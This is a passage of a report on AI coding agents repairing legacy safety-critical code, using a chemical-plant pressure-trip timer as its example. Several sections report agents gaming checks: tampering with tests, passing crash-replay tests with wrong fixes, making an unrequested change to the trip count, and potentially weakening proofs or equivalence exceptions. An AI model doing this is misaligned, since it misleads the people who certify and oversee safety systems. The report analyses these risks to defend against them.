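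This test covered one small task and used models that are now out of date. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected another when Umer pointed it out. A current agent can run the analyser itself and keep editing until the warnings stop, so the violation counts are mainly of historical interest.

Coding rules are also a poor guide to whether a patch is correct. One of the rules that ChatGPT broke forbids casting a calculated value from unsigned to signed or back. MISRA C has a similar rule, which the timer repair breaks by converting `now - deadline` to a signed number. An analyser would therefore flag the requested repair but not the change from three readings to two. The engineer could document an exception or write the comparison as `(now - deadline) < 2147483648u`. This version gives the same answer without the cast and no longer depends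 on how the old compiler converts large values, but it does not remove the bypass fault.

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a model write C++ for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Their system checked the code with a static analyser and unit tests, then tried it in a driving simulator. When a unit test failed, they withheld the details from the model so it could not tailor the code to that test. The plant could use the same precaution. But they demonstrated the method on one new function and did not measure how often such code is wrong.

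Factory machinery often runs on programmable logic controllers, which have their own programming languages. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih and colleagues (2024) raised the success rate of generated controller programs from 47% to 72%, partly by feeding errors from compilers and verification tools back to the models. Those models are old too, and the task was to write new programs. There is little public evidence on how well current agents repair existing controller programs.

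### Agents that cheat

An agent can also get a passing result by interfering with the check. Automated repair had a version of this problem before language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on the PHP programming language in which the program under repair helped determine whether its own tests passed, so a bad patch could affect the result.

Agents can also exploit a weak check without altering it. In the older set of public flaws that Shen and colleagues used, developers had fixed 92 flaws outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of these cases, the agent changed a listed function instead and still passed, because the only test was to replay the crash.

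These scenarios were not repairs to certified software, so the percentages may not carry over. If the lowest rate did carry over, a company with 2,000 patches a year would still have about 16 cases of cheating. Rerunning the tests where the agent can't change them will expose an edited or skipped test. The company should also keep some tests hidden, because a rerun will miss a patch that satisfies only the tests the agent has seen. For the timer patch, the test that moves the clock forward 25 days would be a good one to hide.

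### How human patches compare

People get patches wrong too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to released versions of four large operating systems and found that between 15% and 24% were wrong and had affected users. Some of the published security fixes that Shen and colleagues examined also failed to remove the cause of the flaw.

The human figures can't be compared directly with the similar figure of 20% for Team Atlanta's best agent, because the operating-system fixes had already passed the developers' normal checks and reached users, whereas no person had reviewed the agent's patches. The human figures also leave out mistakes nobody had noticed. A fair test would give engineers and agents the same faults and put both sets of patches through the same review. No good public comparison of this kind exists for certified software.

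Reviewers may also disagree about the same patch. In a study that Wu and colleagues discuss, 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-made patches. Each patch received five judgments, which all agreed for only 118 patches. An error rate for either humans or agents can therefore depend on who judged the patches.

Task difficulty also matters. Sion and April's agent wrote a correct program every time, but the programs were small new services with clear specifications. Repairing old code without a clear specification is harder.

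### What commercial use shows

Companies have merged large numbers of AI-written changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as before, and AI had written about 90% of them.

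The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but little evidence about safety. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they may fix the problem with another patch instead. He and colleagues warn that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

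A fault in business software may come to light quickly because customers use the software every day, but a safety function can go unused for years. Suppose the plant needs its pressure trip once every ten years, and a faulty start-up bypass disables the trip half the time. Unless a deliberate test found the fault first, a real emergency would take about 20 years on average to reveal it, and until then the fault would not show up in a count of reverts.

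The share of the company's pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People therefore checked a smaller share of the changes for the problems that lead to a revert. In code repositories created before 2022, starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones, so the owner of a twenty-year-old controller has little reason to expect the headline gain.

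Direct evidence from certified systems would be much better, but there is no publicly documented case of an AI-written change in a certified aircraft, medical device or SIL-rated system in service. A company could still have shipped one without any public record, because the tests for new approval do not depend on who or what wrote a change.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

These benchmark scores alone don't give the probability that the pressure trip will fail. They measure the share of patches that are wrong, while a safety target limits dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often the conditions that trigger each fault occur in the plant.

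In the old timer code, a delay ends too early if it starts in the last 500 milliseconds before the counter overflows. If high pressure occurs at random times, this affects about one event in 8.6 million. With the agent's repair, the bypass disables the trip for about half of all events. A benchmark would count each fault as one failure, although the second occurs about four million times as often and is far more dangerous.

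The rates also depend on the plant's maintenance schedule, which no benchmark includes. If the plant restarts the controller every 30 days, the counter never overflows and the old fault never appears. The agent's version would still ignore high pressure for the last five days before each restart, or about 17% of the time.

IEC 61508 accordingly classes software faults as systematic, unlike random hardware failures. Adding a second sensor reduces the risk because two are unlikely to fail in the same hour by chance, but a second copy of a program has the same faults as the first. If the plant started two controllers together with the same faulty patch, both would fail to respond to high pressure during the same 24.8 days. The standard therefore sets out methods for avoiding and finding software faults, with stricter requirements at higher SILs.

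These faults are not random in the standard's sense, even though a language model's randomness may determine whether the agent writes them. Once the company ships a faulty patch, every copy contains the same fault.

Some engineers would object that software does have a failure rate in practice, because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably. The proven-in-use argument relies on this and is reasonable for one fixed version with a long record in the same kind of use. A benchmark tests many patches, mostly in unrelated programs, none of which builds up such a record.

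The scores are more useful for planning reviews. If one passing patch in five is wrong, as with Team Atlanta's best agent, 2,000 passing patches would include 400 wrong ones. Reviewers who caught 95% of those would still miss 20, though not all 20 would be dangerous.

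## What formal proof can show about a patch

The timer comparison takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Formal methods prove mathematically that a program has a property for every input covered by the proof's assumptions, and a proof about this comparison fits on half a page. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right property and ensuring that the assumptions hold in the plant.

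### Three kinds of formal analysis

For a deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition that every caller must satisfy and a postcondition that the function then guarantees. A tool turns the code and the contract into logical formulas. An automatic solver may prove them, but harder ones need a proof assistant such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, where a person writes the proof and the software checks each step. Deductive proof can handle almost any property, but it has traditionally taken a lot of expert time.

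A model checker explores the states a program can reach. If a property fails, the tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the failure. Many tools for C explore only a fixed number of steps. The plant's controller runs a cycle every 10 milliseconds, so a check of 1,000 cycles covers ten seconds. The start-up bypass fault appears only after more than 200 million cycles. The engineer can instead let the clock start at any value, but may then get false alarms about states that never occur.

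Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations such as ranges. If a variable always lies between 1 and 10, for example, dividing by it is safe. The ranges include every value that can occur, so the analysis doesn't miss any errors of the kind it checks for, though it may raise false alarms. In 2003 a tool called Astrée used this method to prove that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Astrée would be little help with the trip count, since the program runs without run-time errors whether the count is two or three.

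### What proof can replace

The FAA and EASA both recognise DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Under DO-333, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. The developer must also justify every assumption.

| Ordinary evidence under DO-178C | What DO-333 allows |
|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, design and source code | Formal analysis can replace them for properties that the developer can state mathematically |
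| Tests against low-level requirements | Proof can replace them if the property also holds for the compiled program |
| Structural coverage of those tests | Other checks replace it, including checks that the requirements are complete and that there is no extraneous code or unintended data flow |
| Tests on the target computer | Some are always necessary |

Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for part of the A380's software before DO-333 existed. For old software, the main obstacle is the check that the requirements are complete, which a developer with an incomplete specification can't pass, however good the proofs are. If a proof replaces a test, the proof tool also comes under the qualification rules for verification tools.

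IEC 61508 is more cautious about formal proof, which it recommends for software verification at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends only at SIL 4. It highly recommends testing from SIL 2 upwards. Developers who use formal methods may reduce the scope of their module tests, but testing must remain the main method of validating the finished software against its safety requirements, with analysis as a supplement. The plant could therefore use a proof to justify fewer tests of the timer function, but it would still have to test the pressure trip on the real controller.

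A company can try to prove three things about a patch, each of which needs its own evidence: that the new code meets a specification, that it behaves like the old code except in the repaired case, and that the binary matches the source.

### Proving that the new comparison is right

Let *s* be the clock value when a delay starts, *d* the length of the delay and *e* the time that has really elapsed, all in milliseconds. The specification is that the program treats the delay as over exactly when *e* ≥ *d*. The 32-bit variables hold only remainders after division by 2³²:

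- `now` = (*s* + *e*) mod 2³²
- `deadline` = (*s* + *d*) mod 2³²

When the program subtracts one from the other, *s* cancels out and leaves (*e* − *d*) mod 2³². Each remainder corresponds to exactly one whole number from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. If *e* − *d* lies in that range, reading the 32 bits as a signed number gives *e* − *d* itself, so the sign is correct. Outside the range, the result is off by a multiple of 2³² and the sign can be wrong.

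The pressure trip meets this condition easily. Its delay is 500 milliseconds, so *e* − *d* starts at −500. The program checks once per cycle and stops when the delay is over, so the value never rises much above 10.

In a deductive proof, the range becomes the precondition of the shared timer function, and the prover must show that all four callers satisfy it. The proof succeeds for the trip and the lost-sensor alarm. It fails for the valve test, where *e* − *d* is −2,592,000,000 at start-up, and for the start-up bypass, where the value passes 2³¹ − 1 after about 24.8 days. An engineer who attempted the proof would therefore find both faults that the impact analysis found by studying the callers, and could not accidentally overlook a caller.

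The proof also depends on the compiler. C defines unsigned subtraction to wrap around, so that step is safe on any conforming compiler. The subtraction in the earlier example gives 4,294,966,796, which is too large for an `int32_t`, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Under the 1999 and 2011 C standards (C99 and C11), the result of converting a value that does not fit is implementation-defined, so each compiler's maker chooses and documents it. The conversion may also raise a signal instead of producing a number. Both standards require `int32_t` to store negative numbers in two's complement form, but this does not determine the result of the conversion.

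The repair requires the compiler to keep the same 32 bits, and most compilers do. A proof about the source code has to assume this, so somebody has to confirm it in the old compiler's manual or from the machine code. The all-unsigned version of the comparison doesn't need the assumption, is correct over the same range, and also avoids the MISRA warning.

### Proving that nothing else has changed

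An equivalence check tries to prove that two versions of a program produce the same outputs for the same inputs, except in cases the engineer has listed. This suits old software because the unpatched version takes the place of the missing specification.

For the timer, the exception is the overflow. If neither *s* + *d* nor *s* + *e* wraps, the old comparison is right, because comparing *s* + *e* with *s* + *d* is the same as comparing *e* with *d*. The new comparison is right if *e* − *d* is within its range. The two versions therefore agree when both conditions hold. The range condition is easy to forget, but without it an equivalence checker would find counterexamples like the last two rows below.

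| Case | *s* | *d* | *e* | Does a sum wrap? | Correct result | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delay | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | No | Not over | Not over | Not over |
| The reported fault | 4,294,967,000 | 500 | 0 | Yes, *s* + *d* | Not over | Over | Not over |
| Valve test at start-up | 0 | 2,592,000,000 | 0 | No | Not over | Not over | Over |
| Start-up bypass, day 24.9 | 0 | 120,000 | 2,147,603,648 | No | Over | Over | Not over |

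The same check exposes the altered trip count. Suppose the delay is over, the clock is far from its limit, and the last two readings were high but the one before was normal. The new program trips and the old one does not, so the checker reports a difference outside the permitted exception. It can't determine whether two readings or three are safer, but the engineer learns that the patch changed something nobody requested, even though no document gives the right number. A proof that the delay lasts 500 milliseconds would have succeeded with either count.

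The exception needs careful review because the equivalence proof does not check behavior that falls under it. If an agent wrote both the patch and the exception, it could add "or when two readings are high" to the exception, and the proof would then succeed even if the patch wrongly changed what happens in that case. A person should write down what the patch may change before seeing the patch.

A patched program that is equivalent to the old one also keeps its faults. If the old program ignored a failed sensor, a patched program that ignored it too would pass the equivalence check. An equivalence proof therefore does not show that the old program was safe. It supports the claim that the patch made nothing worse, which is most of what an impact analysis has to establish.

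### Proving that the binary matches the source

A proof about C code applies to the controller only if the compiler translated the code faithfully. One solution is a verified compiler, which comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source requires. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof written in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents helped port such a compiler to Lean in six weeks. But a verified compiler helps only if it supports the plant's processor, and switching to one would change the machine code of the whole program.

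DO-333 allows a developer to apply a source-level proof to the compiled program after showing that compilation preserves the property. A developer can instead prove the property of the binary directly, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026) argues for this approach in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adding that one method then covers programs from many compilers and languages, including handwritten machine code.

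This is attractive for a twenty-year-old controller, since the binary may be the only thing everyone agrees is in use. But the prover needs a mathematical model of the processor. Researchers have good models of common processors such as x86, ARM and RISC-V. If nobody has written one for the obscure chip in an old controller, the plant would have to pay for one and check it against the real chip.

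### DARPA's programmes for old software

Two DARPA programmes tried to make such proofs practical for legacy systems. The first, Assured Micropatching, dealt with binaries whose source code or build process was missing. According to DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program*, it produced small patches for known flaws in embedded systems, with proofs that the patches preserve the system's original functions. The programme's partners included the engine maker Cummins, an Army vehicle centre and two NASA centres.

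Some tools matched the old binary to source code or helped engineers find the faulty instructions. VIBES, from the research company Draper and Carnegie Mellon University, compiles a source-code patch and inserts it into the existing binary. It uses formal verification to prove that it has made only the intended change, and Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* offers this proof as evidence for recertification. Draper developed VIBES during a series of DARPA challenges in 2021 and 2022.

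PATE, from the software research company Galois, comes closest to the equivalence check described above. It compares the original binary with the patched one and tries to prove that their observable behaviour is the same. If it can't, it reports how they differ and under what conditions, which an engineer reviewing the timer patch would want to know.

DARPA says the proofs reduce the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. Draper says only that this "should" happen. Neither account includes a measured comparison or names a civil authority that accepted a micropatch on this evidence, so the programme shows that the tools can be built but gives little indication of how much certification work they save.

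Galois' *Updating legacy systems* describes three tools the company built for the second programme, V-SPELLS. Taphos analyses old C code and, with help from someone who knows the field, draws a model of its parts. Walrus translates selected pieces into SCADE or Lustre, modelling languages for control software. Engineers change the model and generate new C code from it, using either SCADE's generator or Oxide, which checks at each compilation step that the code remains memory-safe.

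A process engineer could probably read a model of the pressure trip more easily than the C code, and might notice that the number of readings had changed. But memory safety means only that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and both the bypass fault and the two-reading trip are memory-safe. Replacing C with generated code is also a much larger change than editing one line. Galois gives no figures for how accurately Walrus translates code or how much time the tools save.

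### What proof used to cost

The standard example of a fully proved program is seL4, a small operating system kernel. It has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The seL4 team reported in 2009 that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself, which ran to about 200,000 lines, and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries.

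A patch raises the further question of what it costs to repair the proof after the code changes. The team reported three cases:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Effort to prove the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| A new mechanism for replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |
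| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Small local optimisations took little effort to prove again. The message mechanism took much more, despite its small size, because it broke invariants (facts that must always hold) that much of the rest of the proof relied on. Line counts are therefore a poor guide to the effort a proof will take, just as they are to the safety of a change. The timer repair is one line, but it adds a condition that four callers must meet.

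At these prices hardly any plant owner would have commissioned a proof for an old controller. AI has changed the prices a great deal.

### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT published *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which presents a proof of xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. They report that the work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. Claude Code agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof. The theorem covers the binary, so they did not have to trust the compiler, and it allows for several processor cores running at once and for power failures at any moment. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

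The comparison with seL4 is rough because the two teams proved different properties, but some work of this kind clearly now takes weeks instead of years. It still took considerable human effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs, made with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in everyday use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, but they don't rule out wrong answers.

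Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in its machine code. Their Google DeepMind agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. Agents also cope with unfamiliar code. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that proved over 90% of its targets in a software project published after its model's release, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

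Research closer to control software has been smaller in scale. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used nine aerospace problems from Lockheed Martin with 58 plain-English requirements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each requirement into assertions in the C code, and the model checker ESBMC tried to prove or refute them. ESBMC settled 27 of the 58 (46.5%), the same number as an established NASA toolchain that needs more manual work. Most of the rest failed because the solver ran out of time.

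About 79% of the properties the model wrote were logically equivalent to those people had written. Some of the others came from misread requirements. In one case, the model did not include the assumption that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which people had added although it appeared nowhere in the documents. The programs had only 41 to 251 lines, and the model is old.

Whether a tool finds an error can depend on its assumptions. In one case, a routine was supposed to pick the middle of three sensor signals by choosing the one closest to their average. When one signal was enormous, rounding erased the effect of the other two, and the routine could pick the smallest. ESBMC found this error because it modelled the real computer's rounding, whereas the NASA toolchain calculated with exact fractions and missed it.

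Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that uses failed proofs to correct new code. A model writes Java from a list of requirements, and FORGE converts the code into formal models for three verifiers. One checks individual transitions between operating modes, another checks for states where the program gets stuck, and the third proves facts about the whole transition model. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt. On three robot controllers of 221 to 618 lines, all 15 runs produced code that passed every verifier, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did.

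FORGE would need considerable work before it could help the plant. It accepts only a restricted form of Java, and the researchers had to write the requirements in the format it needs, including 81 for the largest controller. It also generates its contracts from the Java code, so a wrong threshold in the code could end up in the contract. Writing requirements for an old program by reading its code carries the same risk.

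A commercial version of the idea, GNAT Foundry from the tool maker AdaCore, appeared on 26 November 2026. It combines AI code generation with proof in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* says the product "proves every line". The value of this vendor's claim depends on what the tool proves. SPARK can prove that a program has no run-time errors and that it meets its contracts. A direct translation of the timer's signed conversion would fail SPARK's range check, so somebody would at least have to think about it. Code that tripped after two readings would pass unless a contract required three. The plant would also need to translate its C code into Ada before using the tool.

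### Does a checked proof make authorship irrelevant?

A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. If it confirms that a patch meets its specification for every input, that result holds even if a language model wrote both the patch and the proof. This is why Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not inspect their 1.6 million lines of proof. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, applies the same reasoning to code review. People agree on what the software should do, and a proof, or tests where a proof isn't possible, replaces reading the agent's code line by line.

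Once an assessor accepts a formal proof about a patch, such as the proof of the timer comparison, it doesn't matter who wrote the patch, as far as the proved property is concerned. This argument is better than the one from full verification, which depends on how carefully reviewers read when they are tired and have hundreds of patches to review each month. But somebody also wrote the specification, the model of the program and the list of assumptions, and the proof checker does not test whether these are true of the plant, so authorship matters as much as before if an agent wrote them.

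#### Wrong specifications

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, collected examples of what can go wrong. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning.

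A specification can also be too weak. If the plant specifies only that the controller must not trip until both the delay is over and three readings are high, a program that never trips satisfies the specification. The plant would also need to require a trip within a stated time once those conditions are met. The xv6 theorem is weak in the same way, since it restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it printed output.

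FORGE checks for some empty proofs, such as an invariant that is just "True". A more general precaution, as with tests, is to try the proof on the old comparison and on the two-reading trip. If either passes, the specification is missing something.

The amount people must read is at least manageable. For the Signal proof, they need to read about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, but none of the 6.5 million lines of proof. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of a data compression library. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the models and specifications. A company could divide the work on patches in the same way.

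#### Missing specifications

Old software often has no specification. Equivalence checking helps in such cases, and *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes another method that does. Python has no precise written definition, so Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate functions from its main implementation into Lean. They tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about the translation. The work has covered 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the program or corrupt memory.

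This suggests that proof can be useful even when nobody knows the full requirements, because a crash is wrong whatever they are. A process engineer would still have to choose the number of high readings, because a proof can't determine it.

#### Timing

The timer proof concerns values and assumes that the program checks the deadline in every cycle. If the patch made a cycle take 12 milliseconds instead of 10, the proof would remain valid but the controller would be late. Some abstract interpretation tools calculate an upper limit on execution time, but they need an accurate model of the processor, including its caches. The plant would therefore do better to rely on the measured cycle time.

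#### Hardware

Every proof about a program assumes that the machine behaves as modelled. Leip's proof about an x86 program assumes, among other things, that the program runs on the specific processor in the development machine and that nothing outside interferes with the process. Researchers can reduce such assumptions by also proving the hardware design correct. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) does this for a processor that reorders its instructions to save time. Agents wrote most of the proof scripts and found a mistake in the specification. A proof of the design doesn't rule out physical faults such as a worn-out chip or a blocked pressure sensor.

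The Airbus A320 recall suggests a less obvious danger with checks for values corrupted by radiation. A proof normally assumes that memory holds whatever the program last wrote there. Under that assumption such a check never finds an error, so an equivalence checker would accept a patch that deleted it. To prevent this, engineers have to include corrupted memory in the model or keep a list of protective code that no patch may remove on the basis of a proof alone.

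#### Trust in the checker

Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean pass every proof through a kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step. A correct kernel rejects any invalid proof an agent writes. The software around the kernel is larger and less certain to be correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer reports finding a buffer overflow by feeding random inputs to a verified version of the compression program zlib. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean.

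Such faults are rare compared with wrong patches, and a second checker can catch some of them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean. A more ordinary risk is that an agent weakens the theorem or adds a convenient assumption instead of finishing the proof. The company should store the approved specification where the agent can't edit it, rerun the checker on its own machine and print every assumption the finished proof uses. For the timer patch, that list should be short enough for the assessor to read in full: the range of *e* − *d*, the compiler's conversion rule, the cycle time and intact memory.

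## Who approves the change, and what regulators have said

Even when the proofs and tests are good, a person has to decide that the evidence is sufficient before the patch goes into service. That person sometimes works for a government but more often for the company that made the change.

### Who signs

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every design change itself, so US law lets it delegate the work to a "qualified private person". The FAA can authorise an individual, either a manufacturer's employee or a consultant, to approve certain technical data as a designated engineering representative. Large manufacturers can instead hold an organization designation authorization, under which a unit of their own employees makes findings on the FAA's behalf. The company pays these employees, so the arrangement works only if they can refuse to sign off on a change.

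Regulators also need to know what has changed. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Late in development, Boeing had given a flight control function called MCAS more power to push the nose down, and key FAA certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not known about this change. Congress responded with a 2020 law that requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to tell the FAA about any design change that "would materially alter" the safety information they have already submitted. The FAA's March 2026 notice, *N 8110.120*, reproduces part of that law. People designed MCAS, but an AI agent's unrequested edit could cause a similar problem, because a company can't disclose a change that nobody there has noticed.

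EASA approves design organisations rather than individual engineers. An approved organisation can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. An engineer who did not create the compliance data must verify it. For a major change, the organisation declares that the design complies, and EASA normally approves the change.

ISO 13485, now part of the FDA's quality rule, requires medical device makers to review, verify and approve a design change before putting it into effect, and to validate it where appropriate. The standard doesn't specify the approver's job title, so manufacturers set it in their own procedures. If the patch needs a new 510(k), someone must also state that, to the best of their knowledge, the submission is truthful and omits no material fact.

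The chemical plant's procedures authorise someone, perhaps the engineering manager, to sign off on the new program before it runs. Under IEC 61508, the functional safety assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. The plant's owner remains responsible for the decision, even if the assessor found nothing wrong.

### Authority, competence and accountability

Authority is the right to decide that a patch may go into service. Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience to make that decision well, and accountability is the duty to answer for it. The same person often has all three, but a plant manager may have the authority to release the timer patch without knowing how a computer stores negative numbers, and a contractor may fully understand the patch but have no right to release it.

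A company could technically let an agent release its own patches, but US aviation law largely rules this out. The FAA can delegate only to a person, which its rules define as an individual, a company or a public body. IEC 61508 and ISO 13485 likewise assign duties to people and organisations. If a device maker set up software to release certain changes automatically, the people who set it up would still hold the authority. Letting an agent block a patch is much safer than letting it release one, because a wrong refusal normally causes only a delay.

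It is harder to argue that an AI lacks competence. A good model may know more about clock overflow than anyone at the plant, and the plant could measure how often it finds such faults. But IEC 61508 judges competence by a person's training, experience and qualifications for a particular duty, so the plant would have to present the model's results as evidence about a tool. Those results would also provide little evidence of whether the model understands this vessel and its hazards.

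An AI cannot be accountable, because a court can't fine or imprison it and it has no professional licence to lose. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, states that AI "is not accountable for anything" and that its designer and maintainer are, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The US Supreme Court held in 1975 that executives can be criminally liable for breaches of food and drug law that they had the power to prevent, even if they took no part in them. The same statute covers medical devices, so an executive who left a device's patch to an AI agent would have a poor defence if the patch led to a breach.

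At least one company has tried to blame an AI agent for a regulatory violation. Greenlight Guru's *The Purolea Warning Letter & Validating AI in Medical Devices*, a blog post from a maker of quality management software, describes an FDA warning letter to a company called Purolea. Purolea had relied on AI agents, without human oversight, to draft product specifications and master production records. It told the FDA that the agent had never mentioned the legal requirement to validate its process. The FDA applied its existing rules. The case is not a precedent for source code, because it involved drug manufacturing and Purolea also lacked microbiological testing and a working quality unit. It does suggest that the agency would reject the same excuse from a pump maker.

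### What a signatory must understand

None of the three main standards requires the approver to have written the code or to know the person who did. Approvers have always signed off on work by contractors and former colleagues, and nobody now at the chemical plant wrote the controller's original program.

An approver normally relies on the author who explains the change, the reviewer who checked it and the tester who ran it, and can question each of them. When an AI agent writes the patch, nobody can answer questions as its author unless the engineer who requested it learns it well enough to explain it. If the engineer does, the approver can rely on them as on a human author, without reading the agent's code.

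For the timer patch, the approver should at least know the following:

- The old code can end a delay too early or fail to end it for nearly 50 days.
- The new comparison is safe only if no delay exceeds about 24.8 days and the program stops checking each deadline soon after it has passed.
- Four parts of the program use the comparison, and two of them needed further edits.
- Nobody knows why the trip needs three high readings, so the plant has restored that number.
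- The old program is ready to load if the new one misbehaves, but brings back the need for monthly restarts.

An approver can test the engineer's understanding by asking what would make the patch fail. Someone who understands the new comparison might answer, "It fails 25 days after start-up if the program is still checking the bypass deadline," but someone who has read only the agent's summary probably could not. If nobody can answer, the approver should refuse the patch. Refusing a patch used to mean rejecting what might have been weeks of a programmer's work, but an agent can produce a smaller and clearer version in minutes.

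Approval means little if the approver has no time to consider the patch. If a company ships 2,000 patches a year and each takes an hour to review, a single approver would have to spend about nine hours on them every working day. The company may need more approvers or fewer patches. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA makes a related point about people who supervise AI systems in aviation. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role has to be clear and workable.

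### The FAA

Most of the FAA's 2024 roadmap concerns AI on board aircraft, such as a neural network that recognises images. One of its principles is "Avoid Personification", which means treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA argues that talking about AI as if it were a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation. It would not call an AI a copilot, for example, though it accepts that an AI can perform autopilot functions.

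A shorter part of the roadmap covers using AI to help with safety work. There, the FAA acknowledges that it wrote its existing rules and guidance without AI in mind, but considers them general enough to apply. It warns that AI-generated content can be misleading or entirely false, and holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". This is the closest the FAA comes to a position on AI-written code. The roadmap neither forbids such code nor specifies extra evidence for it.

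The FAA also gives high priority to research on using language models for software development, testing and requirements traceability, since people make mistakes in this work too. It thinks models might be more dependable, although they might also invent material or fail to meet some criteria. It suggests that in the longer term a single model might read everything written about an aircraft, which is more than any person could remember, and look for gaps in the compliance reports.

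The roadmap scheduled two policy drafts for the end of 2024. One was a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and discuss it with the FAA early. It is unclear whether source code would count as a document. The other was a memo listing points to discuss when a company uses AI or machine learning in developing airborne systems and equipment.

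Neither policy appears to have reached a public final version, and there is no sign of a second edition of the roadmap. On 28 September 2026, FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though the agency could still be working on the policies internally. *BWB and AI*, a July 2026 blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions about an aircraft maker that designs with AI, found no FAA rule or advisory circular on the subject. JDA expects the FAA to treat the AI's output as ordinary design data that must meet the existing airworthiness rules. For now, an applicant loses little by naming its coding agent in the software plan, and avoids having to explain the omission if the FAA finds out later.

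### EASA

EASA has published much more on AI than the FAA, but nearly all of it concerns AI that pilots, controllers or mechanics use. Its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and that EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of 10 September, EASA had not responded to them or published the second proposal.

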